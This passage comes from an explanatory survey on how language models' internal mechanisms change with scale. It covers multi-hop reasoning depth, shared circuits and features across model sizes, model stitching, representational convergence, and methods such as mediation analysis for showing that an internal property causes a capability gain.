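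Many failures therefore occur even though the model contains everything it needs to answer. More layers don't solve the problem, since back-patching could still fix more than half of the failures in Llama 3 70B. That model identifies the bridge entity about a third of the way through its layers, with more than 50 left. If it fails because the second hop happens too late, the problem is missing knowledge in the remaining layers rather than too few layers.

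The rates are an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve in practice, because a failure counts as fixed if any pair of layers produces the right answer. Like choosing the best layer for a probe, this favours deeper models, because they have more options to try. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160.

Late hopping can't explain every failure either. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared later when the model failed (layer 11.9 on average) than when it succeeded (layer 8.9), but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models resolve the hops in layer order at all.

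A model can avoid the problem by writing down the intermediate answer. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the lower layers can process it and retrieve his spouse's name. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. Larger models might then improve on long problems mainly by writing better intermediate steps, without taking more steps inside a single pass.

### What the additional layers do

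In all six models, the answer was readable by about the middle of the network. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked what the remaining layers contribute. They compared 132 base models and found that deeper ones generally perform better, even after controlling for other factors related to size. The additional layers might perform new steps, or they might divide the same computation into smaller steps.

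Csordás and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers but still affected the output. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens, the second half had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. The logit lens showed predictions moving steadily towards the final output from about the middle of the network. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and does not build on intermediate results.

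They also tested whether harder questions use deeper layers. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$, the depth score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. In a four-layer model, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2.0, and effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 3.0. A model that solved each additional hop in later layers should have a higher score on questions with more hops. The score did not rise with the number of hops or with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, although each group contained only 20 examples.

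Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations at every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those at every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. If the larger model had instead added new steps after finishing the smaller one's computation, its upper layers should have been hard to predict. The researchers describe the larger model as more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one.

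*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason at length. It found that the models underused their depth across sizes, kinds of training and tasks, but its measures of depth need better validation.

The linear maps are the weakest part of the argument. A best match at the same relative depth doesn't mean the match is close, and the average error mostly reflects whatever varies most in the activations. A new intermediate result could take up a small part of the residual stream and still determine the answer.

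### Swapping intermediate results in newer Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic study, provides evidence that this happens. It uses the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that most raises the model's tendency to output "spider" now or later, averaged over many texts.

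When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. To check that the "ant" direction didn't simply contain the number 6, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Over many prompts, swapping the intermediate result took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, as expected if the model uses the intermediate result to compute the answer.

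Another experiment split a probe for each intermediate result into a part built from these word directions and a remainder. The word directions explained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. A linear map between a small and a large model could therefore predict most of the variance and still miss much of what matters for reasoning.

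The study also tested swaps on 50 two-hop prompts in three models. They succeeded in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's medium and large models. This is weak evidence for an effect of size. With one trial per prompt, swaps succeeded 27 times on Haiku and 35 times on each of the other two, a difference that could be due to chance, and Opus did no better than Sonnet. Haiku may also reason in two steps just as often but represent the intermediate result in a way that the lens captures less well.

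Size had a broader effect on whether models could keep a concept or result active during another task. When the researchers told a model to think about a concept or a calculation while it copied an unrelated sentence, the lens showed the concept or the result more often in larger models. This ability could help a model store intermediate results, but it doesn't show that larger models chain more of them together.

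Opus 4.5 chained two intermediate results in one calculation. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it answered 49. In the lens's list, 21 reached the top about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered for the calculation.

Csordás and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the activation at each token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find the last layer at which the model still depended on it. In arithmetic, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation did not use later layers. Opus may chain steps that the small Llama model computes in parallel, but the two models also differ in training, and the researchers used different methods. Attributing the difference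 to size would require running the same test on several sizes of one model family.

Training alone can change how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained models of 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics problems, and all of them used deeper layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, not the questions. It was also stronger in MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, so later steps can use the knowledge in earlier layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly did not have this effect.

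## What stays the same as language models grow?

A larger language model might contain the features and circuits of a smaller one plus some new ones, or it might use different mechanisms even for tasks that both can do. To tell which, we need to know what the models have in common as well as how they differ. Some mechanisms recur across sizes. For example, the two-step circuit from Dallas to Texas to Austin appears in both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B.

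### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism shared by small and large models is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Zelda Okafor" and later "Zelda" again, the head attends to the token that followed "Zelda" the first time and raises the probability of "Okafor". This takes at least two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies the identity of each token into the next position, and the induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one.

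*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form in every model it examined with more than one layer, from small models without MLPs to full-scale language models. They form during a short phase of training in which in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, improves sharply. All the models have roughly the same level of in-context learning before this phase, and roughly the same higher level after it.

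However, models of different sizes may not rely equally on induction heads. The paper reports fairly strong evidence that these heads produce most in-context learning in small models, but weaker evidence for large ones. Other heads that combine information across layers may form in the same phase, and above some size they could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Finding the same component in two models therefore doesn't show that it matters equally in both.

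### Circuits across the Pythia models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion training tokens. It defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that keeps at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections carry activations from a misleading prompt.

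In the task they studied most closely, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for "subject") use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the other name and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

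To test whether other models use the same steps, the researchers ablated the expected heads at each step and measured the effect on the answer. They then divided this effect by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed at that point. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50 per cent of the effect, and the heads that write the answer accounted for more than 70 per cent. These shares stayed stable over training once the circuit had formed. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, and the 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.

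A share of 50 per cent does not rule out other ways of reaching the answer. The tests also cover only types of attention head that researchers already knew about, so they could miss a mechanism that exists only in larger models.

Individual attention heads change more than the algorithm they carry out. In Pythia 160M, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which continues sequences such as days of the week, stopped doing this late in training, just as a head in layer 11 started. Performance held steady despite these changes. Comparing two models head by head would therefore exaggerate how differently they work.

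The timing was similar across sizes too. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and immediately afterwards the models became able to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any faster, and on the task with John and Mary the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues think this fits the quantisation hypothesis, since the same patterns occur equally often in the training data of all Pythia models.

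Larger models used more heads and MLPs for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks. With at most six model sizes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the one for the task with years does.

The finding that models of different sizes share circuits for these tasks is weak evidence about tasks that larger models do much better. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do, and all the models except the smallest ended training about equally good at them. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

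### Matching features between dictionaries

Features are harder to match across models than known types of attention head, because nobody knows in advance which feature in one dictionary corresponds to which in another. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features that were active on the same tokens. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most activating tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several features matched the same partner. This typically left about a fifth of the pairs.

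They then used two measures to test whether the two models arrange the paired features similarly. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds weighted combinations of dimensions in each model that rise and fall together. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, although random pairings scored below 0.001. The two models therefore share some broad directions but space their features quite differently.

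Both scores cover only the one-fifth of pairs that passed the filters. The features without a partner may reflect real differences between the models, or they may arise because the dictionaries can learn different features even from the same data.

In Pythia, layers 2 and 3 of the 6-layer model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the 12-layer model. This supports the earlier finding in Qwen 2.5 that layers match best at the same relative depth.

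### Moving features with a linear map

Model stitching tests similarity more directly by running the early layers of one model and the later layers of another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, connected the two halves with a linear map,

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b,$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the residual streams of the two models on the same token. They trained one map from the smaller model to the larger and another in the opposite direction, and encouraged each to undo the other. The table gives the loss on web text for three pairs of models.

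| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small start, large finish | Large start, small finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The last column tests whether a larger model is a small one with additions. If the larger model represented all the smaller model's features as linear directions at the matched layer, a perfect map could pass them to the smaller model's later layers without raising the loss above the smaller model's own. The measured loss was higher by 0.21 for Gemma, 0.28 for GPT-2 and 0.61 for Pythia. These gaps are upper limits on the mismatch, because the maps were trained to reproduce activations rather than to lower the loss, and a better map might close part of each gap. The two Gemma models may also be unusually alike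 because both were trained by distillation.

A whole feature dictionary transfers poorly to a larger model. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B left 21 per cent of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42 per cent in the 9-billion-parameter one. Part of the gap arises because the smaller model has 2,304 dimensions, so its dictionary can cover at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584. A transferred dictionary is still a useful starting point for training a new one. In the Pythia pair, starting from it took 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training from scratch to reach about 90 per cent explained variance.

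On most of eight classification datasets, probes transferred from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M worked without retraining. The exceptions were the datasets for identifying programming languages and natural languages, where the transferred features worked only after the researchers retrained the probe on them.

Steering vectors gave the most varied results. Chen and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B to answer 163 English prompts in another language, using a vector either computed in that model or transferred from the 2-billion-parameter model.

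| Language | Answers in that language, own vector (%) | Answers in that language, transferred vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
| French | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 |

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. This may be due more to the map than to the models, because the map was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages in which Greek is rare. In the opposite direction, from the larger model to the smaller one, a Greek vector worked on 48 per cent of prompts, so the two models represent Greek in partly compatible ways. The results for French and Italian show that a transferred vector can work better than a model's own. In such cases, a low score for the model's own vector can't mean that the model lacks the language, because the transferred vector elicits it.

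To find out which kinds of feature transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. They suggest that larger models may use their additional dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. The experiment can't test this directly, because moving a small model's dictionary into a larger model can't reveal features that only the larger model has.

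### The Platonic representation hypothesis

These comparisons involve models from one family. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the broader claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. They give three reasons to expect convergence as models grow: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and larger models are more strongly biased towards simple solutions. If the hypothesis is right, small models differ from large ones partly because each small model falls short of the shared representation in a different way.

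They measured similarity by comparing neighbours. Suppose a collection pairs photographs with captions. For a photograph of a lighthouse, a vision model picks the ten most similar photographs, and a language model picks the ten captions most similar to the lighthouse's caption. If three of the ten pairs are the same, the score for that item is 0.3. For $n$ items and $k$ neighbours, the overall score is

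$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two models' sets of neighbours for item $i$.

On Wikipedia images and captions, language models that predicted text better also represented the data more similarly to vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. But the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, which means they shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this score reflects strong similarity with some noise or large remaining differences.

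### How width and depth inflate similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that some common measures rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure used earlier to compare models trained on different languages. If two models produced completely unrelated random vectors of width $d$ for $n$ items, their linear CKA would be about

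$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 items, that is 0.33 at a width of 512 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still favours wider models. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 items.

Researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which adds a second bias in favour of deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. Choosing a probe's best layer favours deeper models in the same way.

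To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the score $\tau$ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17, and a perfect score remains 1.

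Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, so much of the trend came from width and depth, though not necessarily all of it. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As language models become more capable, their representations therefore increasingly match those of vision models in which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that the distances between items match. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim about neighbours the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

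Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 per cent, so two models may agree because both group lighthouses with other buildings. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items, which requires much finer distinctions. The agreement score between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With ten neighbours among a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with vision models, but the link returned when the researchers enlarged the neighbourhood to 1 per cent of the collection. Recent language models also agreed with vision models less than the 2024 trend predicted from their scores on reasoning benchmarks.

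They also found that pairs of models trained on the same kind of data, including OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. Two sizes of one language model therefore share much of their fine structure as well as the broad categories.

Some of that similarity may come from architecture and input rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Width may have inflated both numbers, but a shuffled baseline would not account for the whole effect. Two untrained networks given the same sentences both preserve some of the similarities between those sentences, so their representations are related. Comparisons therefore need an untrained baseline as well as a shuffled one. The paper also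 finds that the similarity between trained models is concentrated in the layers that process the input, before those that determine the answer.

### A small model with additions?

The larger models in these studies look more like extended versions of the small ones than like new designs. They keep the broad layout and the algorithms for common tasks, but use different and often more components to run those algorithms. A linear map can carry a German steering vector between two sizes of Gemma almost unchanged, which would be unlikely if larger models were reorganised throughout. However, stitching a large model's early layers to a small model's later ones noticeably reduces performance, which suggests that larger models do more than add to smaller ones.

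Some of the rearrangement may be unrelated to size. Bricken and colleagues found that two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points learned features that matched imperfectly. Chen and colleagues stitched only models of different sizes. Stitching two separately trained models of the same size would show how much of the mismatch comes from retraining alone.

The answer could also differ for abilities that only larger models have. If a small model can't solve a problem, it has no counterpart to the large model's circuit for that problem. Researchers would have to break the large model's circuit into parts and check whether the small model already has them.

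## How could one show that an internal property causes a gain in capability?

A model can depend on an internal property that does not explain its advantage over a smaller model. Suppose a large model scores 70 on a test and a small one scores 40, and ablating the same type of feature in both lowers the scores to 50 and 20. Both models use the feature, since each loses 20 points without it. But the gap between them is still 30 points, so the feature explains none of it.

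Ablation alone can't explain the gap in capability between a small and a large model. A researcher also has to show that the property differs between the models and that this difference changes the score.

### Mediation

In statistics, mediation means that one thing affects another through a third, the mediator. An internal property mediates the effect of model size if increasing the size changes the property and this change raises the score. The part of the gain that comes through the property is the indirect effect of size, and the rest is the direct effect.

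*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this approach to gender bias, tracing how it passes from a model's input to its output through particular components. Hanna and Ameisen made a similar measurement in Qwen3 circuits. A larger share of the influence on the output passed through planning features when a model correctly chose "an", although the share was never large. Both analyses concern the route from prompt to output inside one model. To study the effect of size, a researcher has to combine one model with the other's level of the property, as in this invented example:

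| Model | Score with the small model's level of the property | Score with the large model's level |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 46 |
| Large | 52 | 70 |

Raising the property in the small model adds 6 points, and lowering it in the large model removes 18, so the property accounts for 6 or 18 points of the 30-point gap, depending on which model is changed. The estimates differ because the small model lacks something else it needs to benefit from the property. For example, the property might be the ability to find the bridge entity in a two-hop question, such as "John Lennon" when the question asks about his spouse without naming him. A small model that found "John Lennon" more often would gain little if it seldom knew whom such people married. The large model knows many of these facts, so it loses more when it stops finding the bridge entity.

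Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, give a formula that separates these effects. Let $Y_{sp}$ be the score at size $s$ and property level $p$, where 0 stands for the small model's value and 1 for the large model's. In this example, the formula reduces to

$$Y_{11}-Y_{00} = \underbrace{(Y_{10}-Y_{00})}_{12} + \underbrace{(Y_{01}-Y_{00})}_{6} + \underbrace{(Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00})}_{12}.$$

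The first term is the effect of changing size without changing the property. The second, the pure indirect effect, is the effect of changing the property without changing size. The third, the mediated interaction, is the gain that requires both changes. The second and third terms add up to 18, the total indirect effect.

*Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that the direct effect and the pure indirect effect are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models. Here they add up to 18 instead of 30. The discrepancy can be larger, as in an example that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* borrows from Pearl and Mackenzie, where a drug activates proteins and then combines with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the proteins work alone. The proteins would therefore seem to explain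 none of the drug's effect if they were activated without the drug, but all of it if the drug were given and the proteins were blocked.

If a property were only a by-product of size, neither change would affect the scores.

### Changing the property in a trained model

Ordinary ablation lowers a property to zero, but a small model usually has some of it. To measure how much of the capability gain the property mediates, a researcher should lower it in the large model only to the small model's level. The estimate could still be too low, because other parts of the network may take over the missing function. It could also be too high, because the rest of the large model developed alongside the property and may do worse without it than a model that never had it. Ablating random features at least shows how much of the drop in performance comes from general disruption.

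Increasing the property in the small model tests more directly whether the model lacks only that property. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied planning features by five in models that had failed to write "an", and the models improved. If they hadn't improved, planning could still have mattered, because the small models might have been unable to use it.

A successful boost can also make the property seem to explain more than it does. Five times the usual activation may exceed anything in the larger model. If it does, the result shows that the property can help, but not how much of the gap it accounts for. The intervention may also supply part of the answer. Hanna and Ameisen selected features that promoted the planned word or whose top ten example texts contained it at least five times, so they needed to know that word to choose the features. This is less of a concern here than in ordinary steering,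 because the selected features were already active in the model.

### Training at a fixed size

A researcher can also train two models of the same size, one with the property and one without it. Size then can't explain a difference in capability between them. The rest of each network can also adapt during training to having or lacking the property, which avoids the sudden disruption that ablation causes.

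To show that an internal property causes a gain in capability, a researcher has to change that property alone, which is difficult. Suppose a researcher adds translated sentence pairs to the training data to make a model share more features across languages. If the model then answers more questions correctly in French, the reason could be the sharing or the additional French text. A fair comparison would train two models on the same sentence pairs and encourage only one of them to represent the sentences in each pair similarly. Such experiments are also expensive, so they are usually limited to small models, which may lack what they need to benefit from the property. A later section covers experiments of this kind.

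### Comparing models with equal pre-training loss

Comparing models of different sizes with equal pre-training loss shows whether size contributes anything beyond better average prediction. Two studies reached different conclusions.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that larger models did better on downstream tasks even at equal pre-training loss. They trained models of up to 730 million parameters to fill in missing tokens in three collections of artificial text, generated by a random grammar, a simple process with hidden states, and Meta's OPT language models with a restricted vocabulary. Because they knew how each text was generated, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. Among models close to this minimum, increasing the size improved accuracy by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 per cent on the three collections, in tasks such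 as identifying a hidden grammatical category.

These gains were measured with linear probes, which favour wider models, so the probes may account for some of them. But differences also appeared between models of the same size. A 235-million-parameter model scored 49.2 per cent on one grammar task after ordinary training, and 42.3 per cent when training included an additional objective designed to harm such tasks. The losses were almost identical (3.204 and 3.206). A probe on the exactly correct token probabilities scored only 39.7 per cent. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee representations that are useful for other tasks.

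Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage of larger models to flatter solutions, meaning ones where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They show that, once the loss reaches its minimum, random noise in training gradually moves the weights towards flatter solutions. A larger network can imitate any smaller one, so its flattest solution is at least as flat. In the grammar experiment, their measure of sharpness fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, while accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. It is therefore plausible that larger models do better because their solutions are flatter, but the researchers did not vary flatness while holding everything else fixed.

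Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models with the same loss had similar capability, regardless of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. When they plotted scores on each of 12 tests against loss, checkpoints from models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters fell on the same curve. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) had reported a similar result for OPT models on 74 multiple-choice tasks.

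The studies disagree partly because they covered different stages of learning. Du and colleagues point out that the theory in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* applies to models close to the lowest possible loss, whereas large language models are generally far from it. The models Du and colleagues studied still differed widely in loss, and the effect of those differences could easily outweigh a smaller effect of size.

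The two studies also measured capability differently. Liu and colleagues used probes and fine-tuning, which depend on a model's internal representations. Du and colleagues prompted their models, so the scores depended directly on the token probabilities that loss measures. Du and colleagues also judged mainly from plots, where it would be hard to see a gain of two percentage points due to model size.

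Equal loss doesn't make two models identical either, because an average over all text hides differences on particular kinds of text. *Training Trajectories* generated text by favouring tokens that were more probable under a 125-million-parameter OPT model than under a 30-billion-parameter one. The small model kept getting better at predicting this text during training, while the larger models eventually got worse.

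Later tests support parts of both results. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), models that reach a similar loss on the same training data also have similar losses on many downstream tasks, even if their architectures differ drastically. But *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a network of 64 layers and width 2,048 to one of 256 layers and width 1,024. The usual formula gives the same number of parameters for the layers of both networks. After training on the same 250 billion tokens, the wider network had a significantly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied only the strength of a penalty that keeps weights small, and found that some models with similar losses performed differently downstream.

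The clearest recent exception is *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model once with a standard optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and once with a method that favours weights suited to every source of training text. The new method barely changed the loss, which was 1.602 compared with 1.606 for the standard optimiser, but it raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 37.1 to 40.3 per cent. Accuracy rose from 44 to 59 per cent on GSM8K but fell from 32.8 to 29.6 per cent on GPQA.

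Their theory shows how this could happen. In a simplified case where every task's loss has the same bowl shape, the expected loss on a new task is

$$L_{new} = L_{train} + \frac{a}{K}\sigma^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of training sources, $a$ is the steepness of the bowls and $\sigma^2$ measures how far apart the best weights for different tasks are. Two models can therefore have the same training loss and still differ on a new task.

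These studies suggest that loss explains most of the difference in capability between model sizes when the models share data and a training method, but that training can change capability without changing loss. Comparing models at equal loss is less informative across model families, because loss depends on the tokeniser and the text.

Comparing small and large models at equal loss can hide a property that matters. Suppose larger models plan better, which lowers their loss and raises their scores. A small model trained long enough to reach the same loss might then plan equally well and get the same score. The comparison would correctly show that size has no effect apart from its effect on loss, but it wouldn't show that planning is unimportant. A property that still differs at equal loss is more useful to study. If the scores differ too, the property could be the reason, and if they don't,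 having more of it probably doesn't help on that test.

### Scores that make gradual progress look sudden

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly above a certain model size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of score creates this impression. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the whole answer is correct with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers found that models gradually got more digits right in addition problems as they grew.

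A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which an underlying score rises smoothly with model size $s$, as $a\log s+b$, but the benchmark awards a point only when that score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size.

The relationship between loss and accuracy also varies between tests. In the Nexus experiment, loss on GSM8K fell by 0.032 and accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, loss fell by 0.086 but accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

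Coarse scores can also distort a mediation estimate. Suppose a small model gets 60 per cent of digits right, a large one gets 90 per cent, and the property adds 10 points in either model. The property then explains a third of the gain in digit accuracy, whether it is raised in the small model or lowered in the large one. If only complete ten-digit answers count, the total gain is 34.3 points, but raising the property in the small model adds 2.2 points, while lowering it in the large model removes 24.1. This interaction comes entirely from the scoring rule, not from anything the small model lacks.

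However, some jumps remain even with a smoother score. On MMLU, C-Eval and two versions of GSM8K, the models that Du and colleagues trained performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the correct option, and also when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options.

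The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a model's score can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the correct answer. If a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 0.7, and gives each of the others 0.1, its average Brier score is 1.02. If it gives every option a probability of 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it still does not favor the correct option. The models' scores did not fall below 0.75 until they crossed the threshold.

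Averages can create the opposite illusion by making sudden changes look gradual. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which models trained from different random starting points split into two groups, those that learn a task and those that don't. If 2 of 10 small models learn the task and 9 of 10 large ones do, the average rises gradually with size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites sharp changes in internal representations and in the loss on individual examples during single training runs.

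### Whether the property appears before the ability

Checkpoints saved during training can rule out some explanations. If a model acquires an ability before the property, the property can't have first produced the ability, although it may improve it later. If the property comes first, it could be a cause, but so could anything else the model learned earlier. A property can also increase without a gain in ability. Late in training, the one-billion-parameter BLOOM model shared more features across languages but didn't get better at verb agreement.

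The checkpoints also have to be close enough together to show which change came first. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens. The Pythia models formed both induction heads and name-mover heads within the first 8 billion tokens, so with checkpoints that far apart, both would first appear in the same checkpoint.

If a researcher measures the property on a continuous scale but scores the ability by whether entire ten-digit answers are correct, the property may seem to develop first even when the ability did, because the score stays near zero while accuracy on individual digits improves. Both measures should therefore be continuous. Training several copies of a model from different random starting points would give stronger evidence. If the property causes the ability, copies that acquire the property early should usually acquire the ability early too.

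### Dose and response

If a property causes a gain, more of it should usually produce a larger gain, at least up to a point. Across a model family, though, any two things that grow with size rise together, as height and vocabulary do in children. A better test is whether models with more of the property than their size predicts also score higher than their size predicts. Most families have too few sizes for this, so researchers would need several models of each size.

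Varying the property at one model size is more informative than comparing models of different sizes. In the Nexus experiment, Chen and colleagues changed one setting, the inner learning rate, to try to increase gradient similarity, which measures how far different sources of text would push the weights in the same direction. Gradient similarity is a property of the training process rather than a feature, but the same logic applies to features.

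| Inner learning rate | Gradient similarity | Pre-training loss | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimiser | 0.45 | 1.606 | 37.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.598 | 38.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.54 | 1.600 | 39.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.602 | 40.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.622 | 37.7 |

Accuracy rises with similarity over most of the range, as it would if similarity improved accuracy. But the first 1.1 points of improvement came with almost no change in similarity, so they probably have another cause, such as the slightly lower loss or random variation between runs. At the highest setting, similarity was greatest but accuracy fell. The same setting also raised the loss, so this result doesn't refute the proposed effect.

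## Which striking differences turned out to be by-products of training?

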